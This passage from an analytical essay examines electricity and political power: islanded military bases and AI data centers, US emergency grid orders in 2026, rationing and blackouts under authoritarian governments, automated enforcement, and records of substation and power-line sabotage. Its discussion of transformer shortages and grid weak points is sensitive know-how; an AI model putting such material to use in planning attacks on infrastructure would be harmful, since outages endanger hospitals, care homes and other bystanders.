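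The reactors will produce up to 5 MW each, according to *The US Army Is Going Nuclear* (Kantor, 2026). At that size, 20 of them would produce 100 MW, enough for one large AI data center. A base that draws 10 MW would need two, and preferably a third to cover shutdowns. Some designs may be much smaller. TechRadar's *Fort Bragg and four other bases are getting nuclear power plants* puts a reactor's lifetime output at more than 100 gigawatt-hours over perhaps a decade, which averages little more than 1 MW. It also gives a price of $110 million per reactor, but that appears to be the government's $2.2 billion divided by 20, so the full cost is probably higher.

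The program is promising but unproven. Jeff Waksman, an Army energy official, says the program needs reactors that can deliver power for years, not just for a brief demonstration. TechRadar says uranium shortages could slow it. If the reactors work, a base would no longer need daily fuel deliveries or the public grid's line workers, but it would depend on the companies' reactor operators, who are hard to replace.

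Russia already has two larger reactors, of 35 MW each, on the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating power station that has supplied the remote Arctic port of Pevek since 2020. It is a civilian plant, but a similar one could power a naval base. China has built a microgrid with solar panels, batteries and diesel generators on Woody Island in the South China Sea, where it also has a military airfield. Both places are far from a national grid, so the two countries had little choice but to generate power locally. These examples show that Russia and China can run isolated power systems, but not that their ordinary mainland bases could do without the grid. Neither government has much reason to publish failures like those found in American exercises.

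### AI data centers with their own power plants

AI companies have turned to on-site power mainly because a grid connection can take years. In 2024 and 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran a data center in Memphis partly on gas turbines brought in on trailers. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 MW. The company also installed large batteries, which can smooth swings in the servers' power demand.

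Other companies have chosen fuel cells, which convert gas to electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They come in small units, so one failure removes little power, and a developer can often install them faster than a large turbine. In October 2025 the investment firm Brookfield agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Bloom Energy fuel cells for AI data centers. The cells wear out after several years, so a site needs regular replacements from the manufacturer.

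Turbines and fuel cells both usually run on pipeline gas. At 36% efficiency, a 100 MW turbine plant burns about 22 million cubic feet a day. If the pipeline stopped, the plant would need about 27 truckloads of liquefied gas a day, and few sites have the equipment to unload it. A diesel site with a two-day tank would then outlast a gas site with no storage, even though the gas site can run for years in normal times. A data center could keep diesel generators as backup for its gas plant, and a government worried about pipeline crews would probably insist on it.

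A site without a grid connection, like the largest planned AI campuses, also has to supply its own reserve. If five 20 MW turbines carry a 100 MW load, the owner needs a sixth in case one fails and perhaps a seventh to cover maintenance. With seven, the site has 40% more capacity than it uses. A grid spreads that reserve among thousands of customers, so an off-grid site needs more machines per megawatt and more people to maintain them.

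### The emergency orders of 2026

On 12 October 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, issued an emergency order to PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, DC. Demand was high while many power plants and lines were out for maintenance. The order, in effect from 13 to 16 October, allowed PJM to direct backup generators to run as a last resort, just before or during the highest level of emergency alert. The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026) explains that the grid may have to cut off ordinary customers at that stage. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) estimates that more than 35 GW of backup generation remains unused nationwide.

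The order was one of a dozen, counting extensions, that allowed this between May and October 2026. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists them for PJM, Duke Energy in the Carolinas and the Southwest Power Pool in the central states. PJM's June request covered sites that draw at least 50 MW, which includes many AI data centers. The orders permit grid operators to use the generators, but operators don't always do so. PJM came close to using them on the evening of 2 July. Backup generation did run in Florida during cold weather in February, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

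A government could use the same authority during a strike. Suppose a walkout leaves PJM 5,000 MW short, about 3% of its peak demand. Moving fifty 100 MW data centers onto their own generators would close the gap without cutting power to any homes. The generators would burn 8.4 million gallons of diesel a day, about 930 tanker loads, so this would be practical for days but probably not for months. Company technicians would still have to keep the engines running, and the order would be much less useful if they joined the strike.

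Security sites could keep their backup generators in reserve. The July version of PJM's order exempted generators at defense, homeland security and first-responder sites, water plants and gas pipelines (Department of Energy, *Order No. 202-26-33A*, 2026). A January order for Texas also exempted defense sites (Click2Houston, 2026), and the October order probably did the same. Under such rules, a commercial data center uses up its diesel before a military base has to draw on its own.

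### Where the dependence moves

An islanded site doesn't depend on the public grid's workers, but it still needs people to run it. The staff numbers below are rough estimates for a 10 MW base and assume five people for each job that must be covered around the clock.

| Supply | People on site | Time without resupply | Outsiders it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | 5–10 | As long as the tank lasts; often days | Tanker drivers, refinery and depot staff |
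| Gas turbines or engines | 5–10 | Hours, unless the site stores fuel | Pipeline and gas field crews, manufacturers' specialists |
| Solar with batteries | 1–5, mostly on day shifts | No fuel limit, but cloudy weeks can exhaust the batteries | Suppliers of batteries and power electronics |
| Microreactors | 10–20, plus guards | Several years | Nuclear fuel makers, reactor engineers |

Solar power with batteries needs the fewest people but a lot of land and storage. If panels produce a fifth of their maximum output on average, a base that uses 10 MW needs 50 MW of panels, which cover roughly 300 acres. It also needs about 140 MWh of batteries for a 14-hour night, 28 times as much as Fort Hunter Liggett has. A cloudy week would require even more batteries, or some diesel power. For a remote desert base, this might be the safest choice against a strike by electricity workers. A 100 MW data center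 would need ten times as many panels and batteries and ten times as much land, so it is likely to depend on gas or the grid.

Gas sites need turbine mechanics as well as pipeline crews. Technicians on site can change filters and sensors, but a major overhaul takes specialist tools, new blades and engineers from one of a few manufacturers. When Siemens Energy left Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian plants with its turbines lost the manufacturer's support. A plant can run for months or years before a lack of parts and specialists stops it, so mechanics have less leverage in a short strike than pipeline operators. Such shortages are a bigger problem for a sanctioned government than for one that can buy parts freely.

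A site that has left the public grid can still depend on it through the pipelines and water systems that supply the site. Some pipelines have electric compressors, and in February 2021 power cuts in Texas shut down gas facilities that were supplying power plants. Many data centers evaporate water to cool their servers, and most of them get it from a city system with electric pumps. An owner can install a closed cooling system or a large water tank, and a government can give the pipeline and waterworks their own generators, but each addition requires more fuel and more people.

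A state with time and money could solve most of these problems for a small number of sites. It could store diesel beside a gas plant, keep spare parts, and house the operators on the base. Its bases and data centers might then outlast almost any strike. The cameras and phone towers across its cities would be much harder to protect, because most of them draw power from the public distribution lines. Once their batteries ran down, even a fully powered data center would receive little video, and drones and patrol robots would need their own radio links to reach it.

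## Blackouts and the survival of authoritarian governments

Generators can keep a government's bases running during a blackout, but most of the population will still be without power, and many people will blame the government. Protests over power and water cuts led to the removal of Madagascar's president in October 2025. Cuba's grid collapsed repeatedly in 2026, but its government was still in power in early December.

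### Rationing after Venezuela's 2019 blackouts

In early March 2019, a fault on a major transmission line cut much of Venezuela off from the Guri dam, its largest power station, and caused about a week of blackouts across the country. In January, Juan Guaidó, who led the opposition-controlled parliament, had taken an oath as a rival president to Nicolás Maduro, and large protests had followed. *Autocrats in crisis mode* (Morales-Arilla, 2025) uses the blackouts to test whom an autocrat protects in a crisis.

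Morales-Arilla estimated how badly each area lost power by comparing satellite images of its lights at night on 7–12 March with those from the five days before. The study measured loyalty by the local vote for Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, in the 2012 presidential election. Protest counts came from a Venezuelan monitoring group, and deaths in acts of repression from a database of political violence. Data on rationing came from the schedule the government issued at the start of April, which assigned planned cuts to some parishes (small districts) and exempted others.

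The protest estimates rely on a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in two kinds of places:

effect of the blackout = (change in hard-hit areas) − (change in lightly hit areas)

Suppose weekly protests rose from one to four in a city that lost most of its light, and from one to three in a city that lost little. The estimated effect of the blackouts is one extra protest a week. The other two added protests would probably have happened anyway because of the struggle over the presidency. This estimate is valid only if the two cities would have followed the same trend without the blackouts. Hard-hit and lightly hit areas did follow the same trend before the blackouts.

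The table gives the estimated effect of a blackout one standard deviation more severe (roughly the typical difference between areas). The opposition column is for areas one standard deviation below the average vote for Chávez, and the loyal column is for areas one standard deviation above it.

| Outcome | Opposition area | Average area | Loyal area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of escaping rationing | −7.7 points | −4.3 points | −0.8 points |
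| Light at night in later months | −3.4% | −2.0% | −0.5% |
| Protests per week | +1.0 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Deaths in repression per month | +0.21 | +0.02 | −0.17 |

Areas that the blackout hit hard were more likely to face rationing afterwards, unless they supported the government. The drops in protests and deaths in loyal areas may just result from fitting a straight line to the data.

The rationing result compares 1,076 parishes at a single point in time, so it can't rule out every other difference between them as an explanation. Some parishes are easier to reconnect, so Morales-Arilla compared parishes with similar connections to the grid, taking into account their nearest substation and their distance from the dam. The political pattern is clear in that comparison but faint without it. The study leaves out Caracas, which gets special political treatment, but including it doesn't change the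 conclusions. Accounting for military barracks doesn't change them either, so the government wasn't merely sparing the districts around its bases.

The protest result is less certain. If the blackouts had no effect, chance would produce an estimate this large up to one time in ten. The increase came mostly four to nine weeks after the blackouts began, once rationing was in force, which suggests that people were angrier about long, unequal cuts than about the first days without power. But opposition areas had other reasons to protest in those weeks, which included the build-up to 30 April, when Guaidó and a small number of soldiers tried and failed to start a military uprising.

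Morales-Arilla explains the favoritism with a model in which a ruler certainly falls if supporters and opponents both protest, but may survive if only opponents do. Leaving out the cost of repression, the ruler's choice comes down to this:

keep opponents content as well if C < p × R

Satisfying opponents is worthwhile for the ruler as long as its cost, C, is no more than p × R, where p is the chance that protests by opponents alone would bring the ruler down and R is what staying in office is worth to the ruler. If R is $10 billion and p is 10%, it is worth spending up to $1 billion on opponents. A severe crisis raises C and lowers R, so at some point the ruler stops paying and represses opponents instead. Supporters cost less to satisfy because their only complaint is the blackout, while opponents also object to the government itself.

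Maduro stayed in power for more than six years after the crisis, until American forces captured him in January 2026. Favoring supporters may have helped him, but a single case can't show what would have happened without it. Morales-Arilla found no such favoritism after floods killed about 20,000 people in the state of Vargas in 1999, when Chávez still governed under democratic constraints. In sub-Saharan Africa, droughts widened the gap in nighttime light between leaders' home regions and other regions, but only in autocracies.

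### How a government chooses who loses power

Selective supply means giving scarce electricity to the security forces and supporters while others go without. The usual method is to disconnect one district's feeder and leave another's on. Everyone on a feeder keeps or loses power together, so an important customer's neighbors keep their power too.

Aidoo and Briggs (2019) report in *Underpowered* that during frequent outages in 2011 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, some neighborhoods were said to be much more attractive to renters because they shared a section of the grid with the president's house. Their main evidence comes from Accra, the capital of Ghana, where volunteers in 32 neighborhoods texted whenever the power went on or off. The analysis covers two weeks of 2015. On a day when the official schedule promised everyone 12 hours of electricity, the neighborhoods with the worst housing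 got about 7.5 hours and those with the best got about 17.5.

In a survey of 31,098 people with grid connections in 36 African countries, poorer people also reported less reliable power, even within the same district, though the difference was smaller than in the Accra data. Aidoo and Briggs don't claim that poverty itself caused the cuts. The utility may have favored customers who pay their bills, and richer areas may have newer equipment. Aidoo and Briggs also studied wealth rather than party loyalty, and Ghana is a democracy. Their data do show that a published rationing schedule can be very different from the actual supply, and that power cuts can be targeted.

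Keeping the security forces supplied takes far less electricity than keeping supporters happy. Suppose a country has 1,000 MW to meet a demand of 3,000 MW, and it fully supplies its security sites, which use 50 MW, and its hospitals and water pumps, which use 200 MW. If everyone else shares the remaining 750 MW equally, they get about 6.5 hours of power a day. If the government also supplies loyal districts around the clock, using 500 MW, everyone else gets less than three hours.

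It is hard for a government to supply power only to its supporters, because they often live on the same street as its opponents, and a total collapse leaves every district dark until the grid restarts. The government also needs staff who switch the power as ordered. In July 2026, residents of Calabazar, on the edge of Havana, detained two employees of Cuba's state power company and accused them of selling the neighborhood's electricity, according to *Residents of Calabazar, Boyeros Take to Streets After Prolonged Power Outage* (Salinas, 2026). The accusation may have been false, but the residents found it plausible enough to act on.

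### Whether power cuts set off unrest

Most blackouts don't lead to riots. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) looks at past outages to judge whether a cyberattack on a power grid could cause chaos. The 2003 blackout in North America affected 50 million people and caused no unrest. Hurricane Ida in 2021 left over a million households in Louisiana without electricity, many of them for more than a week in extreme heat, and there was no unrest either. A Russian cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 cut power to only 230,000 people for one to six hours.

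The best-known exception is New York in 1977, when rioting during a 25-hour blackout may have caused up to 80% of the economic damage. The city's 1965 blackout had passed without unrest. Johansmeyer concludes that the size and length of an outage matter less than the grievances people already have. According to research reviewed in the article, disasters can also weaken a state's ability to deter violence, and the risk seems highest in semi-democracies. Open democracies offer other ways to complain, while very repressive governments tend to suppress unrest.

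These cases are a poor guide to authoritarian states because most are American and began with a storm or an accident. People in Louisiana could see that a hurricane had knocked down the lines and could expect crews to fix them. Johansmeyer also excludes small, peaceful demonstrations, although they can matter a great deal to a government that normally allows none.

Long periods of rationing have had different effects. In Pakistan, power cuts between 2007 and 2015 reached 14 hours a day. *Demanding Power* (Javed, Hussain and Aziz, 2021) counts about 450 protests over electricity in those years. Its totals vary slightly, and it puts the share with some violence at just under 20% in one passage and 28% in another. Electricity became the country's leading political issue and helped decide the 2013 election, which the governing party lost. The new government invested heavily in power plants, and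 by 2018 the average cut had fallen below three hours a day.

Pakistani voters could replace their government without anyone in the army or police changing sides. People under an authoritarian government can protest just as often, but if elections can't remove the ruler, the protests have to work in some other way.

### Cuba under the fuel blockade

Cuba has had repeated nationwide blackouts since October 2024 because of fuel shortages and old equipment, and they became more frequent after the United States cut off the island's oil in January 2026. Between then and mid-September, Cuba received only one major shipment of Russian crude, about 100,000 metric tons, according to Xinhua's *Cuba suffers another nationwide blackout* (2026). *Cuba Faces Historic Power Outages as Electrical Deficit Exceeds 2,200 MW* (Aguilar, 2026) reported a forecast for one evening in late June of 1,065 MW of supply,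 one-third of the 3,200 MW of demand.

Cuba's grid is so short of power that it collapses easily. It collapsed on 6 July 2026, the third time that year, according to The Straits Times' *‘Agony’ in Cuba amid third nationwide blackout in six months* (2026). It collapsed again on 10 July (Mendoza, *Cuba Faces Its Fourth Nationwide Blackout of 2026*, 2026), on 14 July (Castillo, *Cuba Faces Another Nationwide Power Outage as Energy System Crumbles*, 2026) and at the start of August (Dominican Republic Post, *Grid failure plunges Cuba into nationwide blackout*, 2026).

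CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again* describes the collapse of 18 September as at least the sixth since January, but it was the seventh when the other reports are counted. In October a line failure cut off two eastern provinces (The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026)). The whole network went down again on 13 November, according to Salinas, and had further trouble the next morning. The national grid had then collapsed at least eight times in less than 11 months.

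Protests have been frequent but mostly local. On the evening after the 6 July collapse, people in several parts of Havana banged pots, honked horns and shouted for the lights to come back on, according to CNA's *Protests break out in Havana as Cuba struggles to restore electricity* (2026). The Cuban Observatory of Conflicts, a monitoring group critical of the government, recorded 1,311 protests across the country in May and 542 in October, or about 42 and 17 a day. Two months are too few to show a trend, but the May protests came before the July collapses, so the daily power shortage may provoke as much protest as nationwide grid failures.

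The government has responded to protests by restoring power and sending police. In mid-November, after more than a week without power, residents of Calabazar and a neighboring district set fire to a bridge. Salinas reports that the power came back soon afterwards, and that Communist Party officials and Interior Ministry forces arrived to calm the area. The article describes this as a common pattern. In September, about ten patrol units responded to a protest in another part of the same borough, and police made at least two arrests. Cubalex, a Cuban legal rights group, counted 48% more repressive incidents in the first half of the year.

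The timing of the November reconnection may be partly coincidence, since crews were restarting the whole grid that weekend. But if the pattern is real, reconnecting protesters makes sense for the government. A district that uses 10 MW takes 1% of a 1,000 MW supply, and reconnecting it ends the protest sooner than arrests might. The danger is that other districts learn that burning a bridge gets the power back. The government can reconnect one or two protesting districts at a time but not a hundred, which may be why it also sends police.

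This differs from Venezuela, where the opposition districts that the blackout hit hardest were the most likely to face further cuts. Maduro faced a rival president and had reason to fear that protests would spread, whereas protests in Cuba have been scattered and residents have mainly demanded electricity. A government risks little by temporarily giving in to a neighborhood when the protesters aren't close to overthrowing it.

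On 1 December, residents of Palma Soriano in eastern Cuba gathered outside the municipal government building to demand electricity (Navarro, 2026, *Power Outage Sparks Protest Outside Municipal Government in Palma Soriano*). Almost a year into the fuel blockade, people were still taking their complaints to the same authorities. Cuba's police and army appear to have stayed loyal, and the country has no opposition party that could win an election as Pakistan's did. The blackouts haven't brought down the government, though it might still fall.

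### Madagascar in October 2025

Madagascar's government fell 19 days after protests over power and water cuts began in the capital, Antananarivo, on 25 September 2025. The mostly young protesters organized online. Security forces used tear gas and live fire, and the United Nations soon reported at least 22 deaths, a figure the government disputed. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed the cabinet within days, but the protests continued, and protesters increasingly demanded his resignation.

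On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit responsible for personnel and administration, joined the crowds and called on the rest of the security forces to refuse to shoot their friends, brothers and sisters. Rajoelina left the country, and parliament voted to remove him on 14 October. CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, took power the same day and became president that week.

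The power cuts brought people into the streets, but the president fell because soldiers changed sides. This wasn't unusual for the unit, which had helped put Rajoelina in power in 2009 and could expect to gain influence by switching again. Madagascar also held elections and allowed opposition parties, so it was less repressive than Cuba. The case shows that power cuts can lead to a government's fall, but not that they would do so in a country whose army is more closely controlled.

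### Failing states and failing grids

The political effect of blackouts is easy to overestimate. Governments that run out of money stop repairing power plants and importing fuel, but they also stop paying soldiers and subsidizing food, so they may fall for reasons that have little to do with electricity.

In a hypothetical group of 100 authoritarian states, half are nearly bankrupt. Each of these states has an 80% chance of severe blackouts in a given year and an independent 10% chance of being overthrown by protesters. For the other states, the chances are 10% and 1%. Blackouts have no political effect in this example, yet 9% of the governments with blackouts would fall in an average year, compared with less than 3% of those without.

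In Cuba, it is hard to separate the effect of blackouts on the government's survival from the effects of other pressures. The American blockade is meant to force a change in the country's political system, and it keeps out spare parts as well as fuel, according to the Associated Press's *Cuba hit with another blackout* (2026). If the government fell, the blackouts would be one possible cause, along with direct American pressure and shortages of food and water. The grid was failing before the blockade began, so the blockade does not explain all the blackouts.

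The Venezuelan study handles this problem better than a comparison between countries could, because all its areas had the same government and the same collapsing economy. The severity of the initial blackout also wasn't related to political loyalty after adjusting for local conditions and grid connections. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about where protest and repression increased, but it can't show whether blackouts made Maduro's fall more likely, because it covers only one national government.

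A strike could black out a country with plenty of money and a sound grid. Its government would be in a stronger position than Cuba's or Madagascar's because it could pay its forces and buy fuel. It could also blame the strikers for the blackout, and they really would have caused it. Maduro's government blamed foreign sabotage for Venezuela's blackouts in 2019, but that may not have convinced many people after years of neglect. A strike would therefore probably do less to a wealthy authoritarian state than the history of failing grids suggests.

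### Three routes from blackout to political change

The first way blackouts can threaten a government is by making people who can't cook, sleep or pump water angry enough to protest, as happened in Pakistan, Cuba and the opposition areas of Venezuela. This is the best-documented effect of long power cuts. Protests alone seldom remove an authoritarian government, because it can reconnect a few districts and arrest the organizers.

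A blackout can also make it harder for the state to keep control. Radios, cameras and phone networks fail, and police have to guard shops and direct traffic. The 1977 New York blackout may be an example, although people there also had serious grievances. There is little evidence for this effect. Police in Havana were still making arrests during the energy crisis, and police in Jammu stopped a march during the 2021 strike. Officers with vehicles and fuel can work in a blackout, and protesters find it harder to organize when their phones stop working.

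The third route is defection, in which soldiers or police refuse orders or join the protesters. It decided the outcome in Madagascar. In Venezuela, too few soldiers joined the uprising of 30 April 2019, and Maduro stayed in power.

| Case | Power supply | Soldiers and police | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 2007–15 | Cuts of up to 14 hours a day | No decisive defection | Governing party lost the 2013 election |
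| Venezuela, 2019 | A week of blackouts, then rationing | A small uprising failed | President stayed |
| Madagascar, 2025 | Frequent power and water cuts | An army unit joined the protesters | President removed |
| Cuba, 2024–26 | Repeated national collapses | Apparently loyal | Government still in power in December 2026 |

In the three countries where voters couldn't easily remove the leader, the outcome matched the behavior of the armed forces much more closely than the severity of the blackout. Cuba has probably had the worst power supply of the three, and its government is still in power. Four well-known cases can't establish a rule, however.

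### If the enforcers were machines

No government has yet gone through a national blackout with a mostly automated security force, so any claim about how machines would affect these routes is an inference.

Blackouts would make people just as angry under automated enforcement, but their anger might achieve less. In Morales-Arilla's model, a bigger protest is safer for each person in it because repression is spread over more people. A police force with 1,000 officers could arrest only some of the 100,000 people in a square. Software that identified most of them from camera footage would remove much of that safety, as long as the cameras had power.

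Defection would become much rarer if drones replaced soldiers on the street. CAPSAT's appeal to soldiers not to shoot their brothers and sisters would have no effect on a drone. The people who command, program and repair the drones could still refuse, but there would be far fewer of them than the soldiers they replaced. A revolt like Madagascar's would then depend on a few dozen people in a control center rather than a unit of soldiers who could see the crowd.

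This would also affect the ruler's decision about whom to keep supplied with electricity. In the earlier example, a 10% risk of being overthrown made it worth spending up to $1 billion on opponents. If loyal machines cut the risk to 2%, the limit would fall to $200 million. A ruler with an automated security force might leave opposition districts dark for longer than Maduro did because their protests would be less dangerous.

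Machines would probably strengthen only the capacity route. Without electricity, a robot in constant use stops within hours, while a police officer can still patrol on foot. But the power cut has to reach the machines, and a government that supplies power selectively would connect them first. Because security sites have backup generators and most street cameras don't, a long blackout would probably shut down most of the cameras before it stopped the robots.

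A blackout that affected only homes would be less effective against an automated state than against one that relies on a human army, because there would be fewer armed people to win over. A blackout that cut power to the state's robots and data centers could be more effective. The switches that let a government cut off a hostile district could also let grid operators cut off a police base while homes and hospitals keep their power, which would avoid much of the harm and blame that come with a general blackout. But the operators would have to be at their desks, where the government could quickly find out who had given the command.

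## Records of attacks on substations

Police can easily identify an operator who cuts power to a police base from a control room, but they may never identify saboteurs who damage the grid from outside. A small group of saboteurs also doesn't have to persuade thousands of workers to join them. A few people would have the leverage of a strike if they could black out a region until the government gave in. None of the best-known attacks has won a concession, although one did a mayor serious political damage.

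### Four attacks and their repair

| Attack | Customers cut off | Longest outage | Repair | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | No major outage | None | About four weeks | A national security standard for important substations |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | About 45,000 | About four days | Power back on the fifth day | State of emergency, curfew, tougher state law |
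| Berlin, September 2025 | 50,000 households | About two and a half days | Final repair due in early 2026 | Extra protection for equipment |
| Berlin, January 2026 | 45,000 households | About four days | Temporary lines by the fifth day, further work for weeks | Major emergency, terrorism investigation |

The Metcalf attack damaged 17 transformers and cost the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, over $15 million. The utility avoided a blackout by rerouting power and asking customers in Silicon Valley to use less. The Moore County attack caused a blackout that closed schools, and the state's medical examiner later ruled homicide in the death of an 87-year-old woman whose oxygen machine had lost power. Two years after each attack, police had arrested no one and nobody had made a demand.

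The Berlin attacks damaged power lines rather than substations, but the outages were similar to Moore County's. *Lehren aus dem Blackout vom 09.-11. September im Südosten Berlins* (Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport, 2025), the city interior department's answer to a member of parliament, says that the grid company restored power to about half of the customers by rerouting it. The rest had electricity again by 6 p.m. on the third day. Mobile phone service was poor, so the authorities set up places where people could report emergencies in person.

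The January attack came during snow and frost. It cut power to over 100,000 people and 2,200 businesses, according to *Resilienz in Berlin* by Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues, the report of an expert commission that the mayor appointed. Power returned to two hospitals the same evening, and the commission reports no injuries. Generators and fuel were scarce, and at one clinic 1,800 liters of diesel lasted only about 20 hours. The outage was the city's longest since 1945, according to *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW.

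Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport's *Linksterroristischer Anschlag auf die Berliner Stromversorgung* (2026) reports that, to restore power after the attack, crews worked around the clock to build two temporary high-voltage connections in parallel, with help from Hamburg's grid company and specialists from Austria. Berlin's grid company said its own staff could have done all of the work, but not as fast. The length of the blackout therefore depended partly on line workers, who in this case wanted to end it.

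The January outage was severe for the people affected, but they were less than 3% of Berlin's population. Even if all of them had been without power for four days, the average across the city would have been under three hours per resident (3% of 96 hours). That is still about twenty times the 8.6 minutes that the average Berlin household went without power in all of 2024. The commission warns against scaling up from this case to a citywide crisis, which would be worse in ways that multiplying these figures would not capture.

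Germany had more incidents later in 2026. In June a suspected attack in Reutlingen left thousands of households without electricity into the afternoon, according to n-tv's *Ermittler sehen bei Reutlingen-Blackout linksextremistisches Muster* (2026). In September, after a series of attacks, officials in two states said they couldn't rule out the involvement of a foreign power. The Associated Press' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) reports that police then arrested a 48-year-old man.

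### What the yearly totals count

American utilities must report serious disturbances to the Department of Energy on Form DOE-417, which covers storms and equipment failures as well as physical attacks, vandalism and suspicious activity. Press tallies of these forms show about 90 direct physical attacks in 2021, 163 in 2022, and 185 attacks and threats in 2023. The inclusion of threats may account for some or all of the increase from 2022 to 2023.

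Most of these incidents don't cut off anyone's power. A utility has to report an attack that could have affected the grid's reliability, even if it didn't. NERC's information-sharing center, which collects a much wider range of reports from across North America, received about 2,800 in 2023. About 3% of those incidents, or roughly 84, disrupted supply, and most of the disruptions were small.

The totals are also a poor guide to political motive, because they combine attacks by extremists, copper thieves and vandals, and often nobody knows which of these was responsible. On Christmas Day 2022, two men cut power to thousands of customers in Washington State. One of them told investigators that they had wanted to burgle a business during the outage. Counting every incident as an attempt to coerce the government would badly overstate how common such attempts are.

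The records can also miss attacks, because small attacks on local lines can fall below the reporting thresholds and a utility may record sabotage as an ordinary fault if nobody finds the cause. Utilities probably looked harder and reported more after Moore County, which would make attacks seem to rise faster than they did. Authoritarian governments seldom publish comparable records, and they may blame saboteurs for their own poor maintenance, so the evidence comes almost entirely from democracies.

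No physical attack blacked out a whole region of the United States from 2013 through 2025, but 13 years is too short a record to show that the risk is low. If the chance of such an attack were 20% a year, the chance of 13 years without one would be 0.8¹³, or about 5%. The record therefore makes a yearly risk much above 20% unlikely, but it is consistent with both 10% and 0.1%.

### Spare equipment and slow factories

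Some analysts argue that losing a few key sites could cause a wide outage. This is plausible partly because large transformers take a long time to replace. Manufacturers build them to order because voltage, size and connections differ from site to site. Workers wind much of the copper by hand, few mills make the special steel needed for the core, and each finished unit must pass long tests. A transformer can weigh several hundred tons, so delivery may need special rail cars and months of planning.

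Demand for transformers has also grown beyond what factories can supply, as data centers, new power plants and aging grids all need them at once. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. The IEA reported waits of up to four years for the largest units.

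However, utilities can usually restore power before a factory builds a replacement transformer, by rerouting supply, repairing the damage or installing a spare. Rerouting prevented a major outage after the Metcalf attack, and utilities restored supply in Moore County and Berlin in days. In a US government exercise in 2012, crews moved three spare transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running within a week. Those units were designed for quick installation, and most spares would take longer.

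The long wait for replacements matters more if attacks continue, because each attack uses up spares or leaves the grid with fewer alternative routes, and factories can't replace the losses in time. In Ukraine, the most extreme case, crews have kept much of the grid working through years of missile attacks. Those attacks have done far more damage than any group of saboteurs has done in peacetime.

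Utilities have also spent heavily to make their grids harder to disrupt. After Metcalf, American regulators required owners of the most important substations to assess the risk of an attack and plan for it. Berlin's grid company plans to invest about €3 billion by 2029, though much of that is for expansion and modernization. The company told the city's interior department that no single event would black out all of Berlin. It has an interest in reassuring the public, but both attacks cut power to only a small part of the city. Clean Energy Wire's *German utilities call for crisis electricity reserve following Berlin outage* (2026) reports that municipal utilities want a national reserve of mobile generators that could restore supply within 24 hours. With such a reserve, the next attack of this kind would have much less effect.

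### Why damage is hard to bargain with

A strike gives a government a reason to settle because the strikers can turn the power back on. Nigeria's transmission workers, for example, restored most of the supply within a day of ending their 2022 shutdown. Saboteurs can't offer this, because giving in to them doesn't repair a wrecked transformer, and repair crews will be working on it anyway.

Saboteurs can only promise not to attack again. The government's gain from making a deal with them is

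gain = damage from another attack × (chance of an attack without a deal − chance with a deal)

Suppose another attack would cost $100 million and a deal would lower the chance of one from 30% to 25%. The deal would then be worth $5 million to the government. If a strike costs $100 million a day and would otherwise last ten more days, settling it today saves $1 billion.

Giving in to saboteurs might reduce the chance of another attack only slightly, because they can't easily make a believable promise to stop. They have to stay anonymous to stay free, and a government can't easily negotiate with people it can't identify. According to OSW, Vulkangruppe, the far-left group that claimed the January attack in Berlin, consists of independent cells without a hierarchy, so a promise from one cell wouldn't bind the others. The group said it aimed to strike at capitalism and reduce pollution, and no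 mayor could meet the first aim even under pressure.

A government could still make concessions out of fear without negotiating, such as dropping an unpopular project if attacks continued. That would require a steady campaign with a clear and limited demand, and each further attack would give the police another chance to catch the attackers. None of the four attacks in the table was part of such a campaign.

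Sabotage also harms bystanders first. The January outage in Berlin affected 74 care homes, by OSW's count. Strikers can be selective. In Jammu and Kashmir in 2021, they kept repairing the lines that fed hospitals, while in Berlin that job fell to the grid company after the damage. Strikes can also harm civilians, as they did in Northern Ireland, but strikers can see the harm and restore some of the supply, which saboteurs who have left the scene can't do.

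### Repression and political blame

Attacks on the grid give a government a good reason to expand its police powers. Ford and Burke (2026) report in *Germany news* that federal prosecutors took over the January case within three days and that the authorities offered a €1 million reward. OSW expected the attack to make a proposed law on protecting infrastructure stricter. The city's Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport points to wider police powers against terrorism that took effect in December 2025, in *Linksterroristischer Anschlag / Treptow-Köpenick Stromausfall infolge eines Brandanschlags am 09. September 2025* (2026). It doesn't say that the September attack caused the change, and the reform may well have passed without the attack.

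The investigations have been slow. By July 2026 investigators had apparently identified suspects in the Berlin attacks (Mandurino's *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*, 2026). Four suspects in the September case were contesting the seizure of their phones and other devices (The Munich Eye's *Berlin Power Outage Suspects Challenge Seizure of Mobile Devices*). German police have to respect such challenges, but a harsher government could arrest everyone it suspected and ignore the courts.

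A government whose substations are attacked might first suspect its own grid workers. In 2015 an American homeland security official said an insider may have been involved in the attack on the Metcalf substation, although nobody has proved it. An authoritarian ruler with the same suspicion could put guards in control rooms, vet employees' families and treat the next walkout as terrorism. Sabotage by outsiders could therefore make it harder for the workers to strike.

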